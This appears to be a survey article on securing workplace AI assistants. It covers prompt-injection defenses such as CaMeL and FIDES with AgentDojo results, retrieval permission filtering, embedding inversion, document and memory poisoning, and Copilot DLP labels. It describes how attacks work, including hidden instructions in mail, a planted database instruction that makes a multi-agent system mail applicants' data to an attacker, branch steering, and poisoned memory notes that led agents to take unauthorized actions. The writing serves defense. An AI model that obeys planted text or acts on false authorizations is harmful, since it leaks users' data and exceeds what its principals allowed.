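worked = ask_reader("Hours Tarn's staff worked?", payroll, int)
send_mail("Emil", f"Billed {billed}, worked {worked}")
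```

The planner finished this program before anything opened Tarn's mail, so the hidden line can't add a second `send_mail`, though it may make the quarantined model return a wrong number for `billed`. Under this property, which researchers call control-flow integrity, untrusted text may determine which of the planner's prepared branches runs but can't create a new one. The message to Emil now satisfies the trusted-action rule because both the decision to send it and the recipient came from Dana's request.

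The labels are still necessary when the models are separated. In an example from Nikolaou and colleagues, a program reads a chat channel, uses the quarantined model to find Bob's email address in it, and sends a message to that address. Anyone who can post in the channel could plant a false address, and the program would run as planned but send the message to the attacker. The label on the address shows that it came from the channel, so a policy can block its use as a recipient.

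CaMeL checks its policies against one tool call at a time, which makes some rules hard to express, such as a requirement that an agent resolve or escalate every incident ticket before it finishes. CaMeLoT converts the planner's program into a map of possible states. Before any tool runs, a program called a model checker examines every path through the map for violations. If it finds one, the planner receives a description of the offending path and can revise the program. The map simplifies loops, so CaMeLoT may reject some safe programs.

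### FIDES: planning one step at a time

CaMeL's planner has to account in advance for everything the task might require. FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, lets the planner choose one action, see the parts of the result it is allowed to see, and then choose the next.

FIDES hides a piece of data only if showing it would make the labels on the planner's prompt more restrictive. In a list of emails, the planner might see verified sender addresses and dates, with placeholders for the subjects and bodies. It can use a placeholder in a tool call, and FIDES fills in the real text when the call runs. The planner can also open a placeholder, but the prompt then takes on the label of the hidden text, and later actions may fail the checks.

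A third option is to ask a quarantined model for a limited answer. In an example from Costa and colleagues, a user asks the agent to check recent mail for a meeting request and, if there is one, create a calendar event. The quarantined model may answer only yes or no. FIDES records the answer's type in its label, and a policy can accept an untrusted yes or no because one bit of information is too little to carry an instruction. A second query extracts the date and participants into a placeholder, which goes to the calendar without passing through the planner's prompt. An attacker could still cause a false meeting to appear, but could not make the agent send a file instead.

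*Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) relaxes the separation further. A sub-agent that has read untrusted text can still use whichever of its tools the labels permit.

### Results on AgentDojo

*AgentDojo* (2024), the simulated workplace that Nasr and colleagues also used, has 97 tasks and 629 security test cases that each pair a task with an attack. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) quotes the CaMeL developers' results. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a competing defense, reran CaMeL's released code through an adapter. The FIDES figures come from Costa and colleagues, and the FIDES completion rates below are averages across AgentDojo's four environments.

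| System | Successful attacks | Tasks completed | Undefended agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, developers' result with OpenAI's o3 | None within its threat model | 77% | 84% |
| CaMeL, SecureClaw's rerun | 0 of 629 | 30% | Not compared |
| FIDES with GPT-4o | 0 | 50% | 84%, with 152 successful attacks |
| Ordinary agent with label checks, GPT-4o | 0 | 42% | The same |

AgentDojo's automatic scoring counted three successful attacks against FIDES. Costa and colleagues reclassified them after finding that the scoring sometimes counted actions that FIDES had blocked, messages that its policies allowed, or attacks that only altered text.

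Every design in the table stopped the attacks, but the effect on performance varied greatly. In its developers' test, CaMeL's task completion fell by seven percentage points and it used about 2.8 times as many tokens. In the rerun, it completed only 29 of 97 tasks, while SecureClaw completed 59. CaMeL is sensitive to its setup because the planner has to write code to handle a tool's output before seeing any. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, had to add the exact output format to every tool description to get reasonable results. A weaker model or a less suitable adapter could therefore account for much of the difference.

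Costa and colleagues report that FIDES completed 8% more tasks than a basic agent under the same label checks, but scored 34 points lower than an undefended agent. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, its lead over the basic agent with checks grew to 16 points.

They also labelled as untrusted exactly those data fields that at least one AgentDojo attack used. This is a clear test of the enforcement, but a company labelling its own data doesn't know in advance which fields attacks will use.

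The attacks were also fixed in advance, which Nasr and colleagues showed is a weak test. Narisetty and colleagues point out that nobody had assembled a comparable set of adaptive tests for designs like CaMeL and FIDES. The zeros are therefore weaker evidence of security than the structure of the systems. However persuasive Tarn's hidden line is, it can't add a call to a program that the planner has already written. An adaptive attacker would have to target what the structure leaves open, such as a wrong label, a careless policy or the value of `billed`.

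*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defenses with an automated attacker that learned only whether each attempt had worked. Against PIGuard, one of the detectors that Nasr and colleagues had beaten, the attack success rate on a GPT-4o-mini agent rose from 0% to 28%. Some defenses that restrict the agent's actions still gave protection.

### Several agents, or a screen

Securing each agent in a group separately does not secure the group. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each running CaMeL, and asked it to send a colleague a summary of job applicants. The first agent coordinated the work, the second searched a database, and the third sent messages. The database contained a planted instruction to mail the applicants' details to an outside address.

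The planted text did not change the first two agents' plans. But the coordinator's program inserted the summary into a written request to the messaging agent, and the untrusted label was lost when the text passed between agents. The messaging agent's planner treated the whole request as coming from its user and added a call that mailed the details to the attacker.

Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data separately. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output, and the data keeps its labels when it passes to the next agent. In a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, the average attack success rate across five models was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. One of the five, GPT-5.5, resisted every attack even without CaMeL. The researchers enforced no data policies, so these figures measure only how well the plans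 were protected.

On AssetOpsBench, another set of tasks for groups of agents, running CaMeL in each agent reduced task completion by 21.6 points on average, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest models. With Multi-CaMeL, the reduction for those two models was less than one point larger. Planning without seeing the data seems to hinder better models less.

Agents that operate a screen are harder to secure this way because they normally look at the screen before every click. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planner write a full program in advance, with branches for whatever might appear, such as a login page or a cookie banner. The programs averaged 213 lines and 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and about four branches for AgentDojo tasks. This design kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models on OSWorld, a test of ordinary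 computer tasks.

An attacker can still influence which branch runs. If the program says to dismiss any cookie banner, an advertisement can display a fake one that leads to the attacker's site. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. They used no data policies, because a click has no fixed meaning for a policy to check. They tried comparing the screenshot with the page's underlying code and asking a second model for confirmation, but they devised attacks against both checks.

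### Tasks that depend on untrusted text

Some useful tasks require the agent to follow instructions in a text. In AgentDojo's banking environment, many tasks involve reading a file and doing what it says, such as paying a bill. Once FIDES has shown the file to the planner, its rules require it to block the payment. Costa and colleagues found that the right actions depended on the data in about 43% of banking and Slack tasks, but in only 5% of tasks in the workspace environment, which covers mail, calendars and files. How much useful work information-flow control blocks therefore depends heavily on the kind of task. Tasks that require following a text are also among the most dangerous to leave unprotected, since Ma and colleagues found that attacks succeeded much more often when the user left the choice of action to the text.

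Limited answers help when the planner can list the possible actions in advance. Otherwise, a person can take responsibility for the text. Kolluri and colleagues built PRUDENTIA on FIDES to make this easier. It gives the planner access to the labels and policies, and the planner can prompt the user to endorse a piece of data, which changes its label to trusted. For an emailed to-do list with ten consequential items, one endorsement can replace ten approval prompts. On AgentDojo, PRUDENTIA completed up to 9% more tasks than FIDES without human help, and reduced human interventions overall by a factor of up to 1.9.

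Kolluri and colleagues also think the usual comparison is unfair because it sets a protected agent that gets no human help against an undefended agent that never has to ask, whereas real products often request approval for consequential actions. With label checks, the agent has to ask only about actions that break a policy. This is a good reason to count approval prompts as well as completed tasks. But endorsement gives the attacker a new target. If Dana endorses Tarn's mail without seeing the white text in it, the hidden line becomes trusted too.

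### Who supplies the labels and policies

Every guarantee depends on correct labels. Narisetty and colleagues expect deployments to fail at assigning them correctly at real system boundaries. They note that the deployed form of FIDES treats unlabeled data as trusted, and that a user may paste a stranger's text into a request, which these systems normally trust. Costa and colleagues use an email's sender and recipients to infer who may read it, but someone may have forwarded it to others.

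Writing policies takes less work than expected because a few general rules cover many cases. Costa and colleagues used three rules for all of AgentDojo's tools, and Kolluri and colleagues consider their two rules sufficient for most practical cases. Someone still has to write exceptions for particular tools and departments.

CaMeL and FIDES apply the same policies to every user. Michael and Roesner describe two systems that give users some control. PRUDENTIA lets a user override its default policies for individual requests. GAAP, which analyzes how information flows through the code an agent writes, asks the user for a decision and applies it to later requests too. In most systems of this kind, users can at best label their own request and cannot control the labels on outside data.

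### Labels that spread

Dana's first attempt failed because one untrusted email affected the label on everything that followed. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls the extreme case label explosion, in which every value ends up with every label, so the labels no longer distinguish anything. The problem also appeared in the FIDES experiments, where adding label checks to an ordinary agent cut task completion from 75% to 37% in the workspace environment and from 93% to 20% in Slack.

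Hiding untrusted text in variables is the main remedy, and it raised those two figures to 59% and 48%. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests softer labels that estimate how much information an output contains about each input. An assistant could then ignore a trace of Tarn's mail in a long report. However, someone has to produce the estimate, and an attacker could look for text that influences the model more than estimated.

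### What an attacker can still do

Labels follow data from one value to the next, but information can also leak through the choice of action. Suppose Dana's program opens a supplier's web page only if the payroll file shows that a certain worker is on sick leave. The web request contains no payroll data, yet whoever runs the site can learn about the sick leave from the visit. The confidentiality guarantee that Costa and colleagues prove does not cover such leaks, because preventing them would rule out too many ordinary tasks. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) describes the guarantee as weakest where data and control are interchangeable, since leaks through control can then be efficient. According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL's developers demonstrated two working leaks in their own system, one through an error that an attacker can trigger.

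Untrusted text can also give the user false information without causing a forbidden action. CaMeL's stated scope excludes attacks that only change what a text says, such as a document that produces a misleading summary. If Tarn bills for 400 hours when its workers did 320, or a hidden line makes the quarantined model read 320 as 400, the program runs as planned and Emil receives the wrong number. A stricter policy could refuse to send any value that came from untrusted text, but the assistant could not then fulfil Dana's request, because the billed hours appear only in Tarn's mail. The assistant could use the label to mark the number as coming from Tarn, but Emil would still have to check it against the invoice.

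## Retrieval: which documents reach the model

The labels on Tarn's mail mattered because the mail was in the prompt. In most workplace assistants, the retrieval pipeline chooses which passages from its index of the company's documents go into the prompt. Developers call this combination of search and model retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. A passage can leak through the answer or mislead the model only if it reaches the prompt, so errors in the pipeline can affect both secrecy and accuracy.

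### From the document store to the prompt

The pipeline starts with a program that goes through the company's files, mail and wiki pages and copies their text. It normally uses a service account that may read everything, because narrower access would leave gaps in the index. The document store checks that account's permissions and hands over the text. Each document's access control list stays behind unless the program copies it too. Without it, the index contains the payroll file and Norland's contract but no record of who may read them, and Bob in the warehouse can find both by asking the right question. Arceo and Narsing (2026), in *Securing the Agent*, recommend attaching ownership data at this point, so that everything the pipeline later makes from a document inherits it. (A faithful copy also reproduces mistakes in the store, such as files that somebody shared too widely.)

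The program then splits each document into chunks, often a few hundred words long, because a whole contract would take up too much of the prompt. Splitting loses context: the clause that lets Norland postpone by three weeks may be in one chunk and the requirement of written notice in the next, with the heading "superseded" in neither. A chunk can also contain text with different permissions. If it runs from the last page of the contract into the confidential annex, only people who may read both should receive it.

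Next, a model turns each chunk into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Texts with similar meanings get similar numbers, which is how the search for "late delivery" found the clause about postponement. A vector database stores these lists, usually with the chunk's text and fields such as its date and permissions.

When Alice asks her question, the pipeline computes an embedding for it and searches the database for the closest ones. Comparing it with every chunk would be slow in a large collection, so most databases search approximately. The most common method, HNSW, links each embedding to some of its neighbors. A search follows these links toward the question's embedding and keeps a list of the closest candidates it has found.

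This search ranks chunks by relevance, regardless of who is asking. Arceo and Narsing tested the effect with 300 documents from three invented departments in one index. When users asked about another department's documents, an unfiltered search returned forbidden text in 98–100% of cases. A permission filter reduced that to zero. The questions were designed to retrieve forbidden material, so leaks would be less frequent with everyday questions. The filter also blocked all 90 questions that contained prompt injections, since it doesn't depend on the wording.

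Many pipelines pass the best candidates to a second model that reorders them, and the orchestrator then puts the top few into the prompt. If the orchestrator adds the text without each chunk's source and permitted readers, systems such as FIDES lack the labels they need for their checks.

Filtering the answer is a poor substitute for filtering the search. *Protection Is Not One Event* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) surveys 118 papers on protecting retrieval systems and reports new tests. One output filter eliminated long word-for-word copying from protected documents, but an attacker who asked three questions, adapting each to the previous reply, still recovered 48.3% of the hidden facts from one model.

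### Filtering before or after the search

The simplest permission filter runs after the search. The database finds the ten best chunks, and the application drops those that Alice isn't allowed to read. If she can read 5% of the documents, and permission is unrelated to relevance, an average of 10 × 0.05 = 0.5 chunks remain. In about 60% of searches (0.95^10), none remain, and the assistant reports that it found no terms on late delivery even though the index contains a contract she is allowed to read. Filtering before the search returns the ten best chunks from the documents she can read.

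The application could fetch more candidates to compensate, but it would need 200 to keep ten on average, and it would still end up with fewer than ten a little under half the time. Arceo and Narsing tested a database that could filter only after the search and fetched five times as many chunks as it needed. It found all of the five best permitted chunks in a collection of 100, but only 10% of them in a collection of 1,000 and 0.2% in one of 50,000. Databases that filtered during the search avoided this loss.

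In a real company, permission and relevance are related. Alice mostly asks about her own customers, whose documents she may read, so late filtering would remove fewer of her results than this arithmetic suggests. If she asked about salaries, it would remove more, because nearly all the best matches would be forbidden to her.

Late filtering is also less secure, because forbidden text leaves the database before the filter runs, and a single bug can let it into the prompt. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) rates the method "insufficient alone". Liu and colleagues cite an experiment by Namboothiri in which searching first and checking afterwards exposed forbidden text in 86.1% of queries. A working filter would still keep that text from the user, but any component that runs before the filter, such as the reordering model, could receive it. That exposure matters most if another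 company runs the model.

Even a filter without bugs can leak information about the records it hides. *Plaintext Recovery Against Post-Filtering Access Control* (Espiritu and Cash, 2026) studies databases that run a query over all their data and then remove the forbidden results. The hidden records affected how long the query took or how the database scored its results. With many well-chosen queries, a legitimate user could reconstruct hidden rows in PostgreSQL and approximate the text of hidden documents in Elasticsearch and OpenSearch. PostgreSQL's row-level security, which enforces permissions inside the database, was vulnerable because it filters late for some queries to save time. Alice would find this attack hard to run through an assistant that lets her ask only simple questions, but an agent that writes its own database queries has much more freedom to choose queries that leak data.

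The permission check should also be ordinary software. In *ARBITER* (2025), a language model judged which documents each role could have and was right 85% of the time. Liu and colleagues report that a simple fixed filter scored slightly better on the same task, but fixed filters need accurate labels. They also cite a test in which some retrieval defenses remained vulnerable after the experimenters corrupted 5–10% of the labels.

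### The cost in speed and storage

Filtering during an approximate search takes some care because the links in an HNSW graph run through everybody's documents. If the search visits only the 5% that Alice may read, it can run out of links to follow. If it also visits the others but doesn't return them, it wastes most of its effort. *Don't Stir the Pot! Authorized Vector Data Retrieval via Access-Aware Indexing* (Han, Chakraborty and Mehrotra, 2026) measures that waste by dividing the number of documents in the index by the number the user may read. For Alice the result is 20, so a search that normally keeps 100 candidates would have to keep 2,000.

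A separate index for each role avoids the waste, but a document that ten roles share then takes up ten times the space. Han and colleagues built a compromise called VEDA. It groups documents by which roles may read them, and makes extra copies where they save the most search time. They tested it on a million image embeddings with 82 roles:

| Arrangement | Storage | Searches per second |
|---|---|---|
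| One index, filtered after the search | 1× | 24 |
| VEDA | 1.1× | 2,024 |
| A separate index for each role | 11.4× | 5,766 |

ACORN-1, which filters at each hop through a single graph, was about as fast as VEDA but found fewer than 40% of the results it should have.

Zhong, Lentz and colleagues (2025) had earlier tested another compromise, *HoneyBee*, on a million Wikipedia passages with 1,000 invented users. It answered queries up to six times faster than PostgreSQL's row-level security while using 1.4 times the storage. Much of that advantage disappeared when users had up to nine roles and could read more than a quarter of the documents on average. Han and colleagues likewise use one large filtered index when a user may read more than 80% of the data. In Han and colleagues' tests, HoneyBee was about 9 to 43 times slower than VEDA. Both groups used synthetic permissions and tested their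 own system against rivals, so the ratios may differ on a company's own data.

Speed is rarely a good reason to leave out the filter. The slowest arrangement in the table handles 24 searches per second, or about 40 milliseconds per search. Arceo and Narsing found that checking permissions added about 19 milliseconds, mostly for contacting the authentication server, while the model took several seconds to answer. Thousands of simultaneous users would notice the difference in speed between these indexes, but Alice alone would not, and she would be more likely to notice missing documents.

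### When permissions change

The access list in an index is a copy, and it can go out of date. If the company updates it once a day and an administrator removes Alice's access to a contract just after an update, the index can keep returning the contract to her for up to 24 hours. For removals spread evenly over the day, the average delay is 12 hours. Newly granted access is delayed just as long, but the only harm is that she misses an answer.

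More frequent updates shorten the gap but take more work. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* points out that a policy change requires an update to every chunk. Removing one team from a folder of 1,000 documents with 50 chunks each means 50,000 changes. The company could instead filter the search with its copied list, then check with the document store whether Alice may still read each of the ten results. These ten checks would catch recent removals before any text entered the prompt. Late filtering is useful here as a second check because the first filter has already removed most of the forbidden text.

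Permissions need to be checked again for text that is already in the prompt. Arceo and Narsing warn that earlier passages remain in long conversations without a new permission check. If Alice loses access to the contract at noon, a conversation she began that morning still contains the clause.

### Several readers, one answer

Suppose Alice asks her question in a team chat that includes Bob, who may not open contracts. Her permissions allow the search, but the reply shows the contract's terms to Bob as well. Liu (2026), in *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory*, proposes that a stored item may enter the prompt only if everyone who will see the conversation may read it:

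viewers ⊆ permitted readers

The symbol ⊆ means that every viewer must be a permitted reader. If the software can't identify a viewer, it uses only public items. As in information-flow control, only people allowed to read all of a summary's sources can read the summary.

Liu tested the rule on 10,000 computer-generated conversation histories. Searching by relevance alone put forbidden items into 82% of prompts. With the rule, none of 200,000 prompts contained a forbidden item, which is the expected result if the software applies the rule everywhere. The search also returned more permitted evidence, because forbidden items no longer took up any of the five results.

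One outsider in the chat can still leave the assistant with very few documents to use, so Alice may have to ask in private. The check also covers only the people present when she asks. If a colleague joins next month and can scroll back, the chat service will show them the old answer without repeating the check.

Vendors face the same problem when they keep data from several customers, or tenants, in one index. *Beyond Similarity Search* (2026) simulated bugs in filters that run in the application, and two of 1,000 queries (0.2%) returned another tenant's data. Filtering inside the database reduced the rate to zero. The 0.2% rate is based on only two leaks and depends on which bugs were simulated, but at that rate a service answering a million questions a day would leak data in 2,000 of its answers.

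If each customer has a separate index, a forgotten filter can't mix their documents. Separate indexes cost more to run, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends separation for the most sensitive material. When customers share an index, Arceo and Narsing want the vendor's server to apply the filter, because an attacker who controls a customer's program could skip a filter that runs in that program.

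### Recovering text from embeddings

Researchers can often reverse an embedding, which *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* (2025) defines as generating text approximately equal to the original. Vec2Text, a widely used program, generates a candidate text, then repeatedly computes its embedding, compares that with the target embedding and corrects the text. Because embeddings look unreadable, a company might treat a file of them as less sensitive than the documents.

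According to *Inverting Multi-Vector Visual Document Indices* (2026), researchers recovered 50–70% of a sentence's words from its embedding in 2020, and 92% of 32-token texts exactly by 2023. Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, tested newer commercial models on texts of 60 to 80 characters. Apart from capitals and spacing, they exactly recovered 47.4% of health-related instructions and 24.5% of general ones from text-embedding-3-small embeddings.

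*Ghost Vectors* (Chakraborttii, García Alvarado and colleagues, 2026) used Vec2Text to try to recover text from embeddings that a database had supposedly deleted. Removing an embedding from an HNSW graph can break the paths that searches follow, so databases often mark it as deleted and leave it on disk. The method recovered 25.5% of personal names and 46.4% of locations from deleted biographies of living people, but little of the exact wording. It recovered almost nothing from real intensive-care notes, for which Vec2Text had no special training.

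The attacker in that study needed the raw index files or a backup. Encrypting the embeddings and destroying the key on deletion reduced recovery to zero, as long as no copy of the key survived. Other protections are weaker. Adding noise to embeddings distorts the meaning that searches need. *Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases* (2026) explains that multiplying embeddings by a secret number does not protect them in practice because an attacker can rescale them.

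Inversion matters most when someone obtains the embeddings without the text. If an index stores both, a thief can just read the text. Alice's company should therefore apply the same access rules and deletion dates to its index files and backups as to the original documents.

### Poisoned documents

Permissions control who may read a document but don't ensure that it is true. Someone who can add files to the collection can poison it by planting text to change the system's answers. Unlike prompt injection, poisoning doesn't require an instruction. A forged contract amendment that lets Norland postpone by six weeks would be enough to change an answer.

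PoisonedRAG, an early attack of this kind, was designed to meet two conditions: the search has to return the planted text, and the model then has to produce the attacker's answer. *Semantic Chameleon* (2026) reports that PoisonedRAG succeeded 90% of the time on standard question-answering tests. According to *Detectable Epistemic Attack Layers* (2026), a handful of planted texts could be enough.

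*Knowledge Base Poisoning Attacks and Defense for Policy-Aware LLM-RAG Framework* (2026) describes two well-known defenses. TrustRAG groups documents to find suspicious ones and has a model compare their contents with what it learned in training. RobustRAG has the model answer from each document separately and combines the answers, which limits the influence of any one document. Both need extra model calls, and RobustRAG relies on genuine passages outnumbering poisoned ones. That may be reasonable for a question about geography, which many web pages answer correctly. But the terms of Norland's contract may appear in only one document, so a single forgery would match the number of genuine sources.

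As with prompt-injection defenses, some of these defenses look very strong when tested against fixed attacks. Liu and colleagues cite a guardrail that caught every attack in such a test and wrongly flagged only 1.5% of harmless inputs. But attackers with inside knowledge made other detectors miss up to about 96% of poisoned documents. *Semantic Chameleon* also describes a comparison of 13 attacks and seven defenses, in which combined defenses worked best but left some risk.

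Of the 118 papers that Liu and colleagues surveyed, 108 reported better protection, but only 11 let an attacker adapt over several queries. In *Prevented is Not Protected*, Dahal and Xiong (2026) ran the same questions with and without poisoning, and with and without each defense. The defenses prevented some attacks but also introduced the attacker's answer in some cases where it had not appeared without them, and a single attack success rate does not show these new errors.

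### Memory as an index the agent writes

Many assistants keep a long-term memory of notes from earlier conversations. The assistant writes these notes itself, often without anyone reviewing them. Norland's mail might lead Alice's assistant to save a note that all castings now go to a different depot. A month later, the assistant could retrieve the note without the mail that prompted it, and nothing would show Alice or the model that an outsider had supplied the address.

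*Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents* (2026) breaks a memory poisoning attack into three steps. The agent has to save the attacker's information, retrieve it for a later request, and let it affect an answer or action. A defense can block any of these steps.

The 2024 attack AgentPoison succeeded more than 80% of the time with fewer than 0.1% of entries poisoned, according to *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026). *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) objects that such attacks assume impractical access to the memory or the agent. It adds that one attack through tools worked only if the agent stored the same text hundreds of times, which simply removing duplicates would prevent. The survey describes later attacks that need less access, including one that works through a web page the agent visits during normal use.

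*MemPoison* (2026) found that poisoned memory moved undefended agents' answers to the attacker's target in 55–67% of cases. Sanitizing the memory reduced the rate to 27%, with 93% accuracy on clean tasks. Entries from tools or other agents deserve the strictest checks because they caused more corruption than entries from users. Detecting poisoning from an agent's behavior can raise false alarms in ordinary use. *Detectable Epistemic Attack Layers* cites a study in which patterns that identified attacks in testing also flagged nearly all harmless use that followed a similar course.

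### Marking and restricting sources

Hashemi Natanzi and Tang recommend provenance labels, which record where text came from, and lists of approved sources. For questions about contract terms, Alice's company could limit the search to a folder that only its lawyers can change. Then neither a forged amendment stored elsewhere nor an outsider's email like the one in EchoLeak would reach the model. But if Norland and the lawyers had agreed on a genuine amendment by email last week, the assistant would miss it and give Alice the old terms.

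*Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering* (2026) tested a provenance filter on agents' notes about what people had authorized. The filter kept a note only if every source it cited came from someone entitled to grant permission. This removed most false authorizations that originated with the wrong person. It could not correct notes that cited the right person but misstated the permission or treated an expired one as current. In a sample of 30 such errors, agents took unauthorized actions in 58 of 60 runs, compared with none when the memory was accurate. If Alice approves one letter to a customer and the assistant records that she approved all such letters, a label correctly tracing the note to Alice doesn't help. The mail gateway should check her approval itself, not the assistant's memory of it.

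How much usefulness the application loses depends on how strictly it uses the labels. Displaying a source and date beside an answer excludes nothing, though Alice then has to judge the source herself. Blocking actions based on untrusted text reduces usefulness far more, as the FIDES experiments showed. Removing passages before the model sees them can also make answers much worse. Liu and colleagues cite an anti-copying defense that dropped passages according to their distance from the question and lowered a measure of answer quality from 0.39 to 0.13.

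The company can reduce these losses by choosing approved sources separately for each kind of fact. Mail from Norland's verified address may be good enough for a delivery date, which Norland knows best and Alice can correct later. For a contract change, the assistant could show her the email but wait for the lawyers' copy before acting.

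## Data governance: which data the application may hold and use

A permission filter can confirm that Alice may read a document before any of it enters the prompt, but the assistant may still not be allowed to process it. Suppose a shipyard has sent drawings of a pump room to her company under a contract that forbids putting them through AI software. Alice may open the drawings for her work. If the assistant summarizes them for her, the company breaks its contract, even though nobody has read anything they shouldn't have.

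The company therefore has to check, for every file, whether this person may read it and whether this system may process it for this purpose. Access control lists cover the first check. For the second, companies classify their data by how much harm its disclosure or misuse would do, then write rules for each class.

### From a label to a refusal

A sensitivity label is a mark on a document or message that records how people and software may use it. Data loss prevention (DLP) rules read such marks, or recognize data such as card numbers, and stop software from processing the data or sending it where it should not go. In Microsoft 365 Copilot, according to Microsoft's documentation, the two work together like this:

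1. The company defines a set of labels, such as Public, Internal, Confidential and Highly Confidential.
2. An employee or a program applies one of them to a file.
3. An administrator writes a DLP rule that names a label and tells Copilot not to process anything that has it. The rule can take up to four hours to come into force.
4. Alice asks a question, and Copilot's search finds the file because she may read it. The rule matches the label, so Copilot leaves the file's content out of its answer.
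5. Alice sees a notice that company policy restricted some content. The file may still appear among the answer's citations, and she can open it herself.

The second step achieves little without the third. Microsoft lets companies apply labels without protection and add it later, so Copilot could keep summarizing the shipyard's drawings even after they are labeled Highly Confidential. *Stop Copilot Summarizing Confidential Files with Purview DLP* (Bertram, 2026) advises administrators to check that the rule exists before they promise the legal department anything. The citation in the last step can also reveal sensitive information through a file's title. *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke* (John, 2026) describes a comedy sketch in which Copilot finds a file called "Restructuring Final V3, Don't Share". Citing that file would suggest a restructuring even if Copilot refused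 to summarize it.

Encryption is a stricter alternative. A label can encrypt a file and give each reader separate rights, including VIEW (to open it) and EXTRACT (to copy text from it). Microsoft says that if Alice has only VIEW, Copilot won't summarize the file for her, but she also can't copy a paragraph into an email. Bertram recommends this for the few files that no machine should read. However, Copilot in the Edge browser can still use encrypted text from the open tab unless the company also applies DLP in Edge.

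Other DLP rules check what the user types. If Alice enters a passport number, a rule can make Copilot refuse to answer, or let it answer from company data without searching the web. Asböck (2026), in *Restrict processing of external emails in Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat*, reports a newer kind of rule that lets administrators stop Copilot from using external or untrusted email, though it is off by default. Turning it on would keep Norland's hidden instruction out of the prompt, but it would also keep out Norland's new delivery date.

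### What the rules miss

A rule that checks for labels does not apply to unlabeled files. Windows Forum's *Microsoft Purview Plans to Exclude Unlabeled Sensitive Files and Emails* (2026) describes a planned control that would keep unlabeled files out of answers from Microsoft's Cowork assistant if software had already classified them as sensitive. Microsoft expects to release the control in January 2027.

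Copilot also doesn't recognize other organizations' labels, so Norland's "Confidential" label on a contract has no effect at Alice's company until somebody there applies one of the company's own. Files in a SharePoint site or a Teams group don't inherit its label. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Whole-of-government adoption of generative AI*, an evaluation of a Copilot trial in the Australian public service, mentions an agency whose labels did not work with Copilot because they came from another vendor's product.

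Until spring 2026, Copilot looked up a file's label through the file's SharePoint or OneDrive address, so it could not find the label of a file on Alice's own disk. Microsoft's *DLP policies will be able to block Copilot processing of sensitivity‑labeled files* (2026) announced that Word, Excel and PowerPoint would pass the label to Copilot directly. The documentation still lists calendar invitations and mail sent before 2025 as outside the label rules, and DLP doesn't scan files that a user uploads into a prompt. DLP rules also can't stop Channel Agent, an assistant for Teams channels, from summarizing labeled files. Channel Agent checks the EXTRACT right only for the person who asks, although everyone in the channel sees the answer.

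A label also covers a whole file, but a single page often contains both sensitive and ordinary text. If Norland's contract contains both the late-delivery clause and confidential prices, labeling it for exclusion hides the clause from the assistant, and leaving it unlabeled exposes the prices. *Contextual Candour* (2026) argues that splitting documents more finely is infeasible at scale, and proposes letting the model read everything while regulating what it reveals to each role. That approach relies on the model to withhold the prices, which is unwise if an attacker may be able to steer it. For a standard contract, moving the prices into a separate annex is safer.

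These rules barely address purpose, which is the hardest part of the second question. A customer gives Alice a mobile number so that a driver can call on the day of delivery. The assistant may use the number for that, but perhaps not to draft a sales campaign, and no label on the customer's record distinguishes the two uses. In the Australian trial, staff were unsure whether they needed a customer's consent to draft a reply to the customer using their information. A company can come closer to limiting data use by purpose if it builds a separate assistant for each job and gives it only the data that job requires.

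### Why old permissions matter more now

The first question often has a bad answer as well. Suppose somebody saved a salary spreadsheet in 2019 in a folder open to all staff. To find it, a colleague would have had to know about the folder or go through thousands of others. Now Alice asks the assistant what account managers usually earn, and the search returns the spreadsheet because its contents are close in meaning to her question. The permission filter correctly lets it through because the access list includes her.

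Michael Bargury of Zenity, a company that sells monitoring for AI agents, told John that companies had relied on friction to deter curious employees, and that "agents don't get frustrated or tired." He has seen "many cases" of agents revealing material information to the wrong employees. In the Australian evaluation, which was not produced by a vendor, participants also reported that Copilot had surfaced sensitive data that colleagues had not classified or stored properly. One agency's representative called this a governance problem, "not a Copilot issue". The trial covered over 7,600 staff in more than 60 agencies, according to GovTech Review's *DTA releases report into whole-of-government trial of GenAI* (2024). Neither Bargury nor the evaluation gives the number of incidents.

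Mistakes in access lists can last for years. In *How users use access control*, Smetters and Good (2009) mined more than ten years of records from a company's document-sharing systems. They found that users rarely needed to change access policies, but that the policies they did set were complicated. This means that few people revisit a setting once they have made it, though it isn't evidence of error, because a correct policy doesn't need changing.

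Official investigations have documented several cases:

- At the University of Agder in Norway, personal data lay in open Teams folders from August 2018 until an employee noticed in February 2024, according to EDPB's *Norwegian SA issues administrative fine to the University of Agder* (2024). GRIP's *Norwegian university fined for GDPR violations when using Microsoft Teams* adds that the files were searchable and concerned about 16,000 people. The regulator fined the university 150,000 kroner.
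- At the US General Services Administration (GSA), which manages federal buildings, the inspector general reported exposed personal data in the agency's Google cloud in *Personally Identifiable Information Unprotected in GSA's Cloud Computing Environment* (2015). Ten years later, auditors found sensitive documents open to every user of the agency's Google Drive, contractors included, as described in *Sensitive Information Exposed in GSA's Google Drive* (2025). Six months after that came *Sensitive Information Exposed in GSA's Google Groups* (2025).

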